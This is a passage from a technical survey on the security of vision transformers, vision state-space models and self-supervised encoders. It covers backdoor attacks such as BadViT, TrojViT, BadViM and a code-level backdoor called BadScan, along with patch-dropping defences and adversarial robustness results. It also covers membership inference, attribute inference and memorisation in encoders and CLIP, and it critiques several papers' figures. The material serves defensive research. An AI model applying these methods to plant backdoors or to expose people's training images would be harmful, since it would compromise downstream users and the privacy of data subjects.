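Attention gives an attacker an extra way to strengthen a trigger. Ordinary poisoning relies on the network to learn that a small mark matters. *An Effective and Resilient Backdoor Attack Framework against Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes BadViT, a 2023 attack that instead optimises the trigger to attract attention. In the earlier example, a trigger patch that scores 6 higher than the rest provides two thirds of what every other token receives from that head, which makes it easy for the network to connect the trigger with the target label. According to *Megatron*, BadViT also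 blends its trigger into the image to make it less visible.

TrojViT places several small trigger patches on each image, using that image's attention map to choose their positions. According to *DetectViT* (2026), the attack alters attention-related weights in the classification head and does not change the encoder. A user who downloads only the encoder would therefore not receive this backdoor, and a scan of the encoder would not find it.

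BadViT and TrojViT both depend on changing labels, which an attacker who only supplies images can't do. *Megatron* presents an attack that leaves the labels correct, which is closer to the threat facing SSL encoders. It reports that the attack evades current defences.

The attention that strengthens a trigger can also reveal it. *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Subramanya, Saha and colleagues, 2022) found that methods for showing which part of an image led to a prediction reliably highlighted the trigger in transformers but not in convolutional networks. The paper's defence blocks the highlighted region and classifies the image again, which greatly reduced the attack's success rate. This defence suits triggers confined to one part of the image. On a clean image, the highlighted region is likely to contain the object, so blocking it could remove information the classifier needs.

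### Dropping and shuffling patches

Doan and colleagues' defence uses two operations that a transformer tolerates differently in clean and triggered images. PatchDrop removes randomly chosen patches, and PatchShuffle rearranges the patches. Both act on the image before the network adds positional information.

| Processing | Clean image | Small local trigger | Trigger spread over the image |
|---|---|---|---|
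| Drop patches | Prediction usually stays the same | Attack often fails | No consistent difference from convolutional networks |
| Shuffle patches | Prediction often changes | – | Attack usually still works |

On CIFAR-10 and a traffic-sign dataset, the ViT lost little clean accuracy even when almost half the image was missing. Removing only a few patches made the small-square attack much weaker. Suppose the trigger spans four patches and losing any one of them disables it. Randomly dropping 10% of the patches then disables it with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. Over ten independent trials, the prediction would change at least once in more than 98% of triggered images.

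Shuffling the patches instead breaks up the object, so the network often misclassifies a clean image, but a trigger that covers the whole image survives in the pieces. The defence repeats each operation several times per image and counts how often the prediction changes. Many changes after dropping suggest a local trigger, while unusually few after shuffling suggest one that covers the whole image. The defender needs some clean images to learn how many changes are normal, but doesn't need to know which kind of trigger to expect.

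The main drawback is the computation that the repeated trials require. Ten trials of each kind would add twenty passes through the network for every image, which may be acceptable for a security checkpoint but not for a service that processes millions of photographs. BackdoorIDS has a similar drawback, because it also encodes many masked copies of each image.

The separation also depends on the data and the network. On TinyImageNet, which has more categories, dropping patches lowered clean accuracy more than on the other two datasets, so clean and triggered images were harder to tell apart. In convolutional networks, clean accuracy fell quickly while the backdoor often still worked, and in some tests dropping more patches made the attack more successful. Triggers like TrojViT's might be harder to catch because they are spread over several patches, so the backdoor might still work after one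 is dropped. An attacker who knows about the defence could also train with randomly dropped patches so that the trigger works when part of it is missing.

*DetectViT* looks for disagreement between attention heads when the model processes an incoming image. Its tests include BadViT, TrojViT and two attacks on CLIP encoders, BadCLIP and BadVision.

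## Vision state-space models

Attention seems to be the main reason a single adversarial patch can fool a transformer. State-space models replace it with a running memory.

### How the memory works

For each patch $x_t$, the model updates its memory $h_t$ and produces an output $y_t$:

$$h_t = \bar{A}\,h_{t-1} + \bar{B}\,x_t, \qquad y_t = C\,h_t$$

$\bar{A}$ sets how much of the old memory remains, $\bar{B}$ sets how much of the new patch enters, and *C* sets what the model reads out. A real memory holds many numbers, but this example uses one. If $\bar{A}$ is 0.9, a patch's contribution shrinks by a tenth at every step. About 12% (0.9²⁰) is left after 20 steps, and less than 0.003% after 100. If $\bar{A}$ is 0.99, 82% is left after 20 steps.

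In Mamba, the design behind most vision models of this kind, the decay depends on the patch. The model computes *B*, *C* and a step size Δ from each patch, and $\bar{A} = \exp(\Delta A)$, where *A* is a learned constant. If *A* = −1, a patch with Δ = 0.105 keeps 90% of the old memory and enters with a weight of 0.1, while one with Δ = 3 keeps 5% and enters with a weight of 0.95. An attacker who controls one patch could therefore, in principle, erase most of what came before it. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) describes text inputs that do this to language models, with severe effects on Mamba but not on transformers.

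Vision Mamba (Vim) reads the rows of patches forwards and backwards. VMamba adds two scans along the columns, according to *Rethinking Scanning Strategies with Vision Mamba in Semantic Segmentation* (2024). On a 14×14 grid, a row scan takes 14 steps to get from one patch to the patch directly below it, and a decay of 0.9 per step leaves 23% of the signal. A column scan takes one step. However, VMamba's accuracy on ImageNet was only 0.3% higher with four scans than with one.

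### Where a disturbance should matter most

A model that scans an image in one direction and classifies it from its memory after the last patch should depend most on late patches. *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (2025) tested this on images flattened into sequences of 1,024 pixels and classified from the final memory. It attacked pixels at the start or the end of the sequence and concluded that these models favour recent information.

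Scanning in both directions changes which patches should matter most, because the last patch in one scan is the first in the other. If the model averages its outputs over all positions, patches in the middle should matter most. If a patch's influence is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, the influence of a middle patch adds up to about 10 in each direction, or 20 in total. A patch in the first corner gets about 10 in one direction and 1 in the other, or 11 in total.

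Du, Li and Xu (2024), in *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification*, attacked each of 196 patch positions in turn on 500 images. VMamba was most vulnerable near the centre, while Swin, a transformer with windowed attention, showed no clear pattern. They suggest this is because VMamba's scans end near the centre, but its row and column scans pass the centre halfway through. The averaging argument fits the result better, as does the simpler explanation that photographs usually have their subject in the middle.

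In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2024) removed increasing amounts of the image along each of VMamba's four scan directions to test the effect of scan direction. VMamba was more robust than ViT and Swin in every direction. This would be expected if opposite scans compensate for each other, but ConvNeXt did about as well without scanning, so the scans may not be the reason.

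### Adversarial changes, missing patches and image damage

Malik and colleagues compared released versions of five network families. One of them, MambaVision, combines state-space and attention layers. Each table cell gives the result for a smaller version, then the "base" version. The smaller ViT is ViT-S, because ViT-T has only about a fifth as many parameters as the other "tiny" networks. The corruption error covers 19 kinds of damage, such as noise and fog, on a scale where ResNet-50 scores 100 and lower is better.

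| Network | Accuracy under PGD, limit 1 | Accuracy with half the patches blanked | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 20.2%, 31.0% | 70.1%, 88.8% | 68, 57 |
| ViT | 18.7%, 30.9% | 85.1%, 89.2% | 79, 42 |
| Swin | 12.6%, 30.1% | 91.1%, 93.3% | 78, 65 |
| VMamba | 24.0%, 33.1% | 86.5%, 90.9% | 65, 54 |
| MambaVision | 18.4%, 28.8% | 61.8%, 78.9% | 74, 60 |

The corruption errors given here for MambaVision are averages of the paper's 19 results. The paper reports averages of 67 and 50, which don't match those results and make the hybrid model look better than it was. The smaller MambaVision made more errors than ResNet-50 on images with Gaussian noise.

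VMamba resisted PGD best at both sizes, but its lead over ConvNeXt was only four points for the smaller networks and two for the larger ones. At a limit of 4 levels, every network fell below 1% accuracy. VMamba kept more than 90% accuracy when the attack could use only coarse patterns, even at 16 levels, but against fine patterns at 8 levels, the base VMamba kept 10%, compared with 26% for the base ViT.

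Du and colleagues found that VMamba had a much larger advantage over Swin under a five-step PGD attack at the same limit of 1 level. The tiny version of VMamba kept 28.3% accuracy and the tiny version of Swin kept 7.3%, while the base versions kept 33.8% and 21.6%. In both studies the gap narrowed as the networks grew. Vim also did better than DeiT, the transformer closest to it in layout, with 36.1% accuracy against 16.4% for the small versions.

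#### Is the advantage real?

Du and colleagues tried to explain the advantage by blocking the gradient through *A*, *B*, *C* or Δ, one at a time, so that the attack ignored how the image affects that parameter. Blocking *A* changed nothing, and they attributed this to its gradient being hard to estimate. But *A* is a learned constant that doesn't depend on the image, so blocking it could not have changed the attack.

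When the attack ignored Δ, the base VMamba's accuracy fell from 33.8% to 23.2%, so using the full gradient had weakened the attack. The paper calls this a defensive capability of Δ, but an attacker can avoid it by leaving Δ out. That shrinks the base VMamba's lead over the base Swin from 12 points to less than two. The small VMamba keeps a lead of more than nine points, and the tiny one isn't affected, because ignoring Δ weakened the attack on it. A better attack might lower Swin's accuracy too, so the comparison needs attacks tuned to each design.

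State-space models also did well against Patch-Fool, which can change the pixels in a few patches by any amount. With one randomly chosen patch under attack, Vim-small kept 63.5% accuracy, VMamba-S 59.9%, Swin-S 52.6% and DeiT-S 6.6%. With four patches, their accuracies were 21.0%, 13.7%, 6.0% and zero, respectively. These results fit the view that unrestricted attention makes DeiT vulnerable, although Patch-Fool was designed to exploit attention and may be a weaker test of networks without it.

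Adversarial images transferred most easily between networks with similar layouts. For Vim, transfer was easiest with DeiT, and for VMamba it was easiest with Swin, which also processes images in stages. Whether a network uses memory or attention therefore only partly determines which images fool it.

#### Where the studies disagree

The two studies mostly agree on how the models handle missing information. Swin is more robust to the loss of whole patches, and VMamba to the loss of scattered pixels. With 10% of the pixels blanked, the tiny VMamba kept 85.9% accuracy and the tiny Swin 74.4%. Malik and colleagues write that state-space models were the most robust overall to randomly dropped patches, but on their 16×16 grid Swin outperformed VMamba at every level of loss and every model size.

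Two studies disagree about how VMamba compares with Swin when image patches are shuffled. Du and colleagues found that VMamba lost more accuracy than Swin, and that its tiny and small versions fell behind even when the image was cut into only four pieces. Malik and colleagues found the two almost level, with 91.7% for the tiny VMamba and 90.7% for the tiny Swin at 16 pieces, and 73.7% and 76.6% at 64. Malik and colleagues used the second version of VMamba. Du and colleagues' paper came out in March 2024 and probably used the first, which may account for the difference.

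Neither study matched the training recipes. The base ViT had the lowest corruption error in the table, but it was pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger dataset. In comparisons of transformers and convolutional networks, changing the recipe was enough to remove an apparent advantage in adversarial robustness, and a lead of two to four points could easily come from the recipe too. Good results on clean images also don't always carry over to altered ones. In object detection, VMamba-S scored 70.9 to Swin-S's 69.1 on ordinary photographs, but 56.2 to Swin-S's 56.7 when the backgrounds were altered.

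### Backdoors from poisoned data

The fading memory suggests that a faint trigger in every patch should work better than a strong trigger in a single patch. If the memory keeps 90% of its value at each step, a trigger that adds 1 in one patch has only 0.12 left after 20 steps. A trigger one-tenth as strong that appears in every patch adds 0.1 at each step, and its total levels off at 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1.

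In *Exploring Robustness of Visual State Space model against Backdoor Attacks*, Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2024) poisoned labelled training data for Vim and three other networks. One of the three, MambaOut, has blocks similar to Vim's but without the state-space step. The middle columns of the table give averages over 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 and 10 on traffic signs. The last column gives results for the BadNets attack, which puts a trigger patch in a corner of the image.

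| Network | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, traffic signs | BadNets success, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.9% | 91.5% | 80.5% | 75.9% |
| DeiT-tiny | 91.0% | 62.3% | 63.4% | 95.5% |
| Vim-tiny | 86.2% | 71.1% | 61.5% | 99.2% |
| MambaOut | 83.5% | 43.0% | 47.6% | 35.3% |

Vim was about as vulnerable as DeiT. A single-patch trigger also worked very well on ImageNet, so fading memory does not protect a network that can learn to retain the trigger.

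Lee and colleagues conclude that the state-space step makes Vim more vulnerable, because MambaOut resisted backdoor attacks better. They fine-tuned Vim on ImageNet for three passes over the data and MambaOut for ten, though longer training would normally make a backdoor more effective. On traffic signs, BadNets worked better on MambaOut (60.4%) than on Vim (48.5%). On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 had the highest clean accuracy and attack success, and MambaOut had the lowest, so MambaOut may have resisted partly because it learned less well.

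The paper's own trigger repeats faint dots in every patch. With 0.3% of the images poisoned, it succeeded 88.1% of the time on Vim, compared with 40.2% for BadNets. At a 2% poisoning rate, dropping a fifth of the patches cut BadNets' success rate from 99.2% to 38.8%, but the repeated trigger still succeeded 94.1% of the time. These results agree with the arithmetic above, but the repeated trigger also succeeded more than 98% of the time on the three networks without a state-space memory.

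The same problem affects the explanation for a stronger attack, *BadViM* (Wu and Zhang, 2025), which assumes that the attacker controls the training. BadViM finds the image frequencies to which the network is most sensitive and spreads a faint trigger over the whole image at those frequencies. An extra loss term pulls the final memory of a triggered image towards the average memory for the target class. The attack succeeded at least 99.5% of the time on Vim and VMamba. On Vim, it still succeeded 99.1% of the time after patch dropping and 98.5% after JPEG compression.

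Wu and Zhang argue that the memory is a central point of failure, because an attacker who controls it controls all the information the model holds about the image. But BadViM also succeeded more than 99.7% of the time on ResNet-18 and more than 98% on MambaOut, neither of which has such a memory. With BadScan, a 2024 attack, the model's accuracy on triggered ImageNet images was only 6%, which means that the attack worked. Wu and Zhang list this figure as the attack's success rate.

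### A backdoor in the architecture

*BadScan* (Deshmukh, Nagaonkar and colleagues, 2024) puts the backdoor in the program that runs the network. The altered program checks two small areas of each image for a pattern too faint to see. VMamba scans the patches as usual unless the pattern is present, in which case the program scrambles the scan, for example by picking patches at random with repeats and dropping a fifth of them. The model's memory then fills with a jumbled version of the image. The attacker can make the model fail but can't choose which wrong answer it gives.

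On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 93% on clean images to 6% on triggered ones. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, it fell from 94% to 15%. The 93% ImageNet baseline is odd because the same paper reports about 66% for VMamba on clean images in its other ImageNet tests, and the best published versions of the model reach about 84%. The size of the ImageNet drop is therefore uncertain, but a scrambled scan would harm any version of the model.

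The backdoor survives retraining because it is not stored in the weights. When Deshmukh and colleagues trained the altered VMamba from scratch on CIFAR-10, the trigger still cut accuracy from 94% to 15%. A model previously poisoned with BadNets, when retrained the same way, classified triggered images as accurately as clean ones.

A user who checks only the weights would find nothing wrong, since the weights could be identical to those of a clean model. Fine-tuning on trusted images doesn't help either. Methods that search for a trigger by adjusting it gradually, such as Neural Cleanse and DECREE, would probably miss this trigger, because an exact comparison of bits provides no gradient. The remedy is to check the code, or to load the weights into an independently written copy of the network. Developers who download a new architecture are more exposed than those who use a standard ViT, because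 they often have to run the publisher's code.

Deshmukh and colleagues also tested ordinary poisoning of a third of the training images and measured how far accuracy fell. In nearly every test, VMamba lost the smallest share of its clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, BadNets reduced accuracy from 93.4% to 66.5% for VMamba, from 94.4% to 50.3% for ViT-S, and from 95.2% to 7.0% for MLP-Mixer, which has neither attention nor a memory. On ImageNet, MLP-Mixer was slightly more robust to the same attack than ViT-S. Lee and colleagues' results were less favourable to state-space models, possibly because they tested Vim instead of VMamba, or because they counted images assigned to the target class instead of lost accuracy.

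### Evidence from 2026

Little new work tests these models directly. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) tests several attacks on Vim-S, the base MambaVision and other models. The attacks can only query the model, up to 100 times per image. Four earlier attacks succeeded 8% to 32% of the time on Vim-S, 6% to 27% on DeiT-B, and less often on MambaVision, at 3% to 21%. DeiT-B is more than three times the size of Vim-S, so the small difference between their results is weak evidence about the effect of architecture.

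*MuonSSM* (2026) replaces MambaVision's state-space blocks with a modified version. It reports fewer errors on corrupted images and higher accuracy on naturally difficult photographs, but neither test involves an attacker.

The robustness and backdoor results above come from a few papers, mostly on supervised ImageNet classifiers with fewer than 100 million parameters. *CLIMP* (2026) trains Mamba encoders on images and captions, as CLIP does, so an attacker could poison the captions as well as the images. No published study appears to have tested whether a Mamba encoder learns a trigger from captions as readily as a transformer does.

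## What encoders reveal about their training images

An attacker may want to extract information from an encoder rather than make it give a wrong answer. If hospitals jointly train an encoder on their patients' scans, anyone who can tell that a particular person's scan was in the training set learns that the person was a patient at one of them.

### Why attacks on classifiers fail on encoders

Membership inference against a classifier relies on the model being more confident and more often correct about images it was trained on. He and Zhang ran attacks of this kind on ordinary classifiers and on linear classifiers built on contrastive encoders, and found that the contrastive models leaked less. With a small convolutional network on CIFAR-100, the attack was right 93.1% of the time for the supervised model and 62.5% for the contrastive one, compared with 50% for guessing. The supervised model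 was 68 percentage points more accurate on its training images than on new ones, while the gap for the contrastive model was 25 points.

They attribute the difference to contrastive training, which shows the encoder a differently cropped and recoloured copy of each photograph every time, making the original harder to memorise. Only the final linear layer trains on the originals, and it has few weights to memorise them with.

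An encoder on its own gives the attacker only a vector, without a label or confidence score. In *EncoderMI*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021) adapted several older attacks to this situation. Attacks on a downstream classifier trained on different images than the encoder was were between 47% and 55% accurate. Attacks that treated the vector as a list of confidence scores were about 50% accurate. Some of the leakage that He and Zhang measured therefore probably came from the linear layer, which they had trained on the same images as the encoder.

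### Comparing views of the same image

After many passes over the data, a contrastive encoder may embed two views of a training image more similarly than two views of a new image, and EncoderMI exploits this difference. The attacker needs a separate collection of images and the ability to submit images to the encoder and read their embeddings.

The attacker first trains a "shadow" encoder on half of that collection, so the attacker knows which images are members (used in training) and which are not. For each image, the attacker makes ten views, embeds them, and computes the 45 similarities between pairs of embeddings. The attacker then trains a small network to distinguish members from non-members using these similarities, and applies it to the target encoder.

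Liu, Jia and colleagues tested this on encoders trained with MoCo for 1,600 passes over 10,000 images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 91.4% when the attacker knew the kind of training data, the network design and the training method, and 86.2% when the attacker knew none of them. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 categories of small photographs, accuracy ranged from 88.7% to 96.5%. A cut-off on the average similarity reached 86.6% on CIFAR-10, so most of the information is in that average.

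He and Zhang had also tried using several views of an image, but they combined the classifier's outputs for those views, and the attack was no stronger. Using several views seems to help only when the attacker compares their embeddings directly.

### Comparing parts of an image

EncoderMI suits encoders that learn by matching views of an image, which masked autoencoders don't do. *A Unified and Scalable Membership Inference Method for Visual Self-supervised Encoder* (Zhu, Zha and colleagues, 2025) extends PartCrop, a 2024 attack that doesn't require knowing the training method. PartCrop relies on the observation that an encoder locates a part of an object, such as a dog's muzzle, more sharply in its training images than in new ones.

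PartCrop cuts 128 random pieces from an image, each covering 8% to 20% of it, and embeds them. It compares each piece with the encoder's embeddings for all *N* positions in the whole image and converts the similarities into shares $v_1, \dots, v_N$ that add up to one. It then measures how far these shares are from an even spread:

$$e = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{1}{N} \log \frac{1/N}{v_j}$$

With four positions, shares of 0.25 each give *e* = 0, while shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give *e* = 0.43. A second measurement compares the shares with random values. A small network learns to recognise members from all these numbers. The attacker needs a separate embedding for each position, and a service that returns one vector per image would not provide these.

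In the main tests, the attacker learned from half of the training images and half of the test images. Each cell shows EncoderMI's accuracy, then PartCrop's.

| Encoder | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 53.2%, 57.7% | 51.7%, 58.4% | 50.2%, 66.4% |
| DINO | 66.4%, 59.1% | 55.5%, 60.6% | 63.9%, 56.1% |
| MoCo | 60.8%, 78.8% | 57.3%, 77.2% | 62.3%, 73.8% |

EncoderMI did little better than guessing on MAE, but PartCrop's results show that MAE does leak some information about which images it was trained on. An attack may therefore fail because it relies on the wrong signal. PartCrop is not consistently better, since EncoderMI beat it on DINO for two of the three datasets.

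### Measuring the size of an embedding

The simplest of these attacks needs one query per image and no shadow encoder. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Better Features Mean Greater Risks*, noticed that embeddings of training images tended to be shorter vectors than embeddings of new ones. Contrastive losses use cosine similarity, which ignores length, so they don't directly optimize for this difference.

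The LpLA attack measures the embedding lengths of some images known to be in the training set and some known not to be, then fits a bell curve to each group. It assigns a new image to the group whose curve is higher at the length of that image's embedding. In tests on ResNet-50 encoders trained on 20,000 images for 2,000 passes, the attacker knew 2,000 of the training images. Across three datasets, the attack's accuracy was about 50% for MoCo v1, 72% to 77% for v2, and 91% to 98% for v3.

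Sun and colleagues conclude that more useful encoders usually leak more about their training images, but some of their results don't fit this pattern. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, MoCo v2 and v3 had nearly the same classification accuracy (52.3% and 52.1%), yet three older attacks were 59% to 67% accurate on v2 and 72% to 76% accurate on v3. With a small vision transformer, moving from MoCo v1 to v2 raised classification accuracy by nine points, but the attacks' accuracy stayed close to chance.

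### What the accuracy figures leave out

The three studies all tested EncoderMI on MoCo encoders trained on CIFAR-10, with very different results.

| Study | Encoder | Training images | Passes | EncoderMI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Jia and colleagues | MoCo v1, ResNet-18 | 10,000 | 1,600 | 91.4% |
| Zhu and colleagues | MoCo, ResNet-18 | 50,000 | 1,600 | 60.8% |
| Sun and colleagues | MoCo v1, ResNet-50 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 49.4% |
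| Sun and colleagues | MoCo v3, ResNet-50 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 96.0% |

The size of the training set explains part of the variation, since Liu, Jia and colleagues found that the attack weakens as the set grows. It can't explain why the attack failed completely on MoCo v1 in one study but succeeded in another that used half as many images. The attacker also had different help, with a shadow encoder in the first study and known training images in the other two.

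Average accuracy is also a poor guide to whether a positive result is reliable. In the best CIFAR-10 test by Liu, Jia and colleagues, the attack caught 93.5% of members, and its precision implies that it also flagged about 10% of non-members. If someone checked a million images, 1,000 of them from the training set, the attack would correctly flag 935 and wrongly flag about 103,000, so fewer than one in 100 flagged images would be members. A stricter cut-off would help only a little, because precision in that test rose only slightly when the attack caught a smaller share of members. PartCrop's best result has a similar problem, since it caught 67% of members and flagged roughly 10% of non-members.

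A better measure is the share of members an attack catches when it may flag only one non-member in 1,000. Sun and colleagues list values of 0.8% to 3.3% for LpLA on MoCo v3, where guessing gives 0.1%. However, in their comparison of three older attacks, every such value matches this formula to within rounding:

$$0.1\% \times \frac{\text{precision}}{1 - \text{precision}}$$

The values therefore seem to be extrapolated from the ordinary cut-off, assuming that precision stays the same at a stricter one. The real catch rates could be higher or lower. Neither of the other two studies gives this measure in its main results.

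### Tests on released encoders

Outsiders can't easily test these attacks on a released encoder, because they need images that were certainly in the training set and comparable ones that certainly weren't. OpenAI has not published CLIP's training data, so Liu, Jia and colleagues collected 1,000 pictures from Google image search that CLIP might have trained on. For non-members, they joined pairs of other pictures side by side, since CLIP would never have seen those combinations. They did the same with pictures from Flickr. EncoderMI was 66% to 75% accurate.

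The joined pictures make this result hard to interpret. Random crops of a picture that is half bus and half clock will often show different things, so their embeddings would be less similar in any encoder. Running the same test on an encoder trained on none of the pictures would show how much of the result comes from the joining.

Sun and colleagues examined Meta's published MoCo encoders, whose training images are known to come from ImageNet. The LpLA attack was up to 77.9% accurate at telling training images from non-members on v2, and up to 67.4% on v3. But the non-members they describe came from CIFAR-100, whose pictures are 32 pixels wide, so the attack may have been telling sharp photographs from blurry ones. ImageNet's own validation images would have been a fairer comparison.

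### Sensitive attributes

An embedding can also reveal facts about a picture that the system's owner never meant to extract. In attribute inference, the attacker has someone's embedding but not the photograph, and trains a small network on other embeddings to predict an attribute such as race. If the encoder is public, the attacker can make those embeddings from any labelled photographs. Unlike membership inference, the attack works on pictures the encoder never trained on, so it threatens anyone whose embedding a company stores.

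He and Zhang trained contrastive and supervised models to classify faces by gender, then tried to infer which of five racial groups each person belonged to from the models' embeddings. With ResNet-18, they were correct 70.1% of the time using the contrastive embeddings and 42.2% using the supervised ones. Always guessing the largest group would have been correct 42.1% of the time, so the supervised embeddings revealed almost nothing about race.

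A contrastive encoder is trained to distinguish each photograph from all the others, so it keeps any features that help, including those associated with race, whereas a network trained only to predict gender does not need to keep other features. Keeping more features also makes the contrastive encoder useful for tasks its developers did not foresee. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the contrastive encoder had additional training on 100,000 unlabelled images and the supervised network was trained only on gender. A supervised encoder trained on ImageNet's thousand categories might reveal more than the gender network.

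He and Zhang's defence, Talos, trains the encoder against an opponent, a small classifier *C* that tries to predict the sensitive attribute from the embedding. The encoder minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Talos}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_C$$

where $\mathcal{L}_C$ is the opponent's error. The minus sign rewards the encoder for making the opponent fail, and λ sets how much this matters relative to matching views. The opponent and the encoder take turns to train.

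Talos lowered the accuracy of race inference from 70.1% to 60.2%, with little effect on gender classification or membership inference. This removed about a third of the attacker's advantage over always guessing the largest group. An older defence, Olympus, hid attributes better, but it made membership easier to infer because it fine-tuned the whole network on the original images. On a set of scene photographs, membership inference was 63.1% accurate with Olympus and 51.3% with Talos.

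Talos also requires every training image to be labelled with its sensitive attribute. A team with a billion unlabelled photographs doesn't have those labels, and would have to decide in advance which attributes to protect.

### The "déjà vu" test

Membership inference tests whether an encoder was trained on an image, while memorisation concerns how much of the image it retains. In *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?*, Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023) tested whether an encoder could link part of a training photograph's background to the object in that photograph.

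An encoder can link a patch of water to a water animal through ordinary learning, because many photographs show the two together. The researchers call a link between parts of a training photograph memorised only if another encoder, trained on similar data without that photograph, would probably not make it. They split ImageNet into three separate parts, trained encoder A on the first and encoder B on the second, and kept the third for decoding the embeddings.

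The test takes a photograph from A's training set and cuts out the largest piece of background that doesn't touch the labelled object. Encoder A embeds the piece, and the test finds the photographs in the third part with the most similar embeddings. If most of them show black swans, the test predicts that the labelled object is a black swan. It then repeats the procedure with encoder B. In one example, the piece was a patch of plain water from a photograph of a dam. The most similar photographs showed dams with encoder A, but sea turtles and submarines with encoder B.

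When encoder A was trained with the SSL method VICReg, the test was right about nearly 95% of the images in its most confident 1%. To compare encoders, Meehan and colleagues use a "déjà vu score", which is A's accuracy minus B's, each measured on the 20% of images where that encoder's answers are most confident.

They also counted individual images and found that, after 1,000 passes, the test could recover the labels of more than 15% of the training images with A but not with B. Under 5% showed the opposite pattern, which can only be chance. They subtracted the second figure from the first and concluded that VICReg had memorised at least 10% of its training images in this sense.

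Some memorised details were more specific than the labels. ImageNet has one category for badgers, yet background pieces from photographs of European or American badgers retrieved other photographs of the same species.

In practice, an attacker would need the exact background of a training photograph, for example from a published copy with a person cropped out. The experiments used a version of ImageNet with blurred faces, so they don't show that an encoder memorizes the identities of people in its training images.

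### What increases memorisation

With 300,000 training images, longer training raised VICReg's score from under 10 points after 250 passes to over 30 after 1,000. The gap between a linear probe's accuracy on training and test images, which is the usual check for overfitting, barely changed over the same period, so a developer who relied on it would have missed the increase.

The choice of loss mattered as much. VICReg and Barlow Twins scored above 30 for memorisation, compared with 10.0 for SimCLR, 8.0 for BYOL and 8.9 for a supervised network. BYOL was also the method most vulnerable to Saha and colleagues' patch backdoor, so its low score does not indicate general safety. Within VICReg, giving more weight to the term that pulls views together greatly reduced memorisation and hardly affected accuracy. VICReg's recommended setting was close to the worst for memorisation.

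Most of these scores come from the projection head, which users normally discard. Embeddings from the encoder itself scored lower, so the published part of a model leaks less than the projection head. But Meehan and colleagues could still reconstruct some training images from encoder embeddings with low scores. Fine-tuning on the same images lowered the score at first, but it had almost fully recovered after 20 passes.

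### Does memorisation help an encoder?

Another measure, SSLMem, doesn't need object labels. It compares how closely an encoder matches different views of an image with how closely encoders trained without that image match them. *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024) uses it to show that encoders memorise unusual images most, and that this memorisation improves accuracy on downstream tasks. If a rare kind of object appears in only a few photographs, the encoder may have to remember those photographs to represent the object at all.

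If so, protecting privacy by removing the images most at risk would also make the encoder worse. Average privacy scores would be less reassuring too. Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026) warn in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* that a model which looks private on average can expose outliers badly. Removing the exposed images before training often doesn't solve this, because other images then become exposed.

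SSLMem and the déjà vu test sometimes give different results. Both give higher scores on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, but only the déjà vu test gives MAE much higher scores than other SSL methods. The SSLMem paper suggests that MAE learns strong links between background fragments and the object because it has to fill in most of the picture from a few visible patches. The déjà vu test measures these links.

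### Memorisation in CLIP

For CLIP, the déjà vu test embeds the caption of a training image, finds the closest pictures in a public collection, and checks how many of the objects in the training image also appear in those pictures. A second CLIP model, trained without that image-caption pair, shows how many objects the caption alone would suggest. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) reports that CLIP could recall objects that the caption doesn't mention. Randomly altering the text during training was the most effective remedy and did not severely reduce the model's usefulness.

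*Captured by Captions* (2025) argues that this test counts only objects, and so misses memorised layouts and visual patterns, and that a suitable public collection may not exist. The paper's own measure, CLIPMem, works directly on the embeddings. In the earlier work, the remedies for memorisation tested with the déjà vu method made CLIP somewhat less useful, whereas the CLIPMem experiments showed no such trade-off.

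That also contrasts with the SSLMem result, but both can be true. Memorising a rare animal may help an encoder, but CLIP learns from captions, and an encoder gains little from memorising a caption that is wrong or describes the picture badly.

### Near-duplicates

Web collections contain many copies of the same picture with small differences, such as a crop or a watermark. If the training set contained a resized copy of a photograph but not the original, an attack may wrongly identify the original as a training image.

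Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, tested a strong membership inference attack on a language model trained on news articles. They set the attack to flag 1% of absent articles as training data under clean conditions, but it flagged 99.7% of absent articles when the training data contained a similar version. Removing the closest duplicates and retraining did not fix the problem.

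If π is the share of absent items that have a near-duplicate in the training data, the overall rate of false alarms is

$$(1-\pi)\,P_{\text{clean}} + \pi\,P_{\text{duplicate}}$$

With the rates above and π = 10%, false alarms rise from 1% to about 11%.

The researchers also trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with and without eight altered copies of selected photographs. With the copies included, the attack's score for detecting whether the exact photograph was present fell from 0.55 to 0.11, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They did not test SSL encoders, where the problem could be worse because SSL trains an encoder to treat altered copies of an image as the same, and EncoderMI measures how well it has learned to do so. A positive result would then support a claim that a company used a picture or something very like it, which may be enough for a privacy complaint but not for a dispute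 over a particular file.

### Encoders trained on a billion images

No published study appears to have tested membership inference or memorisation on an encoder trained on a billion or more images. The largest test described here was on CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs, and that test had no confirmed members.

There is reason to expect less leakage per image at that scale, because each image is used far fewer times in training. The encoders in the main tests of EncoderMI, PartCrop and LpLA made 1,600 to 2,000 passes over their training images, and even He and Zhang's made 100. DINOv3's first training phase made only about 2.4 passes over its 1.689 billion images. VICReg's score tripled between 250 and 1,000 passes, so the number of passes could matter a great deal. Some images will have had more exposure than average, because they have near-duplicates or belong to a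 public dataset that the team drew on more often.

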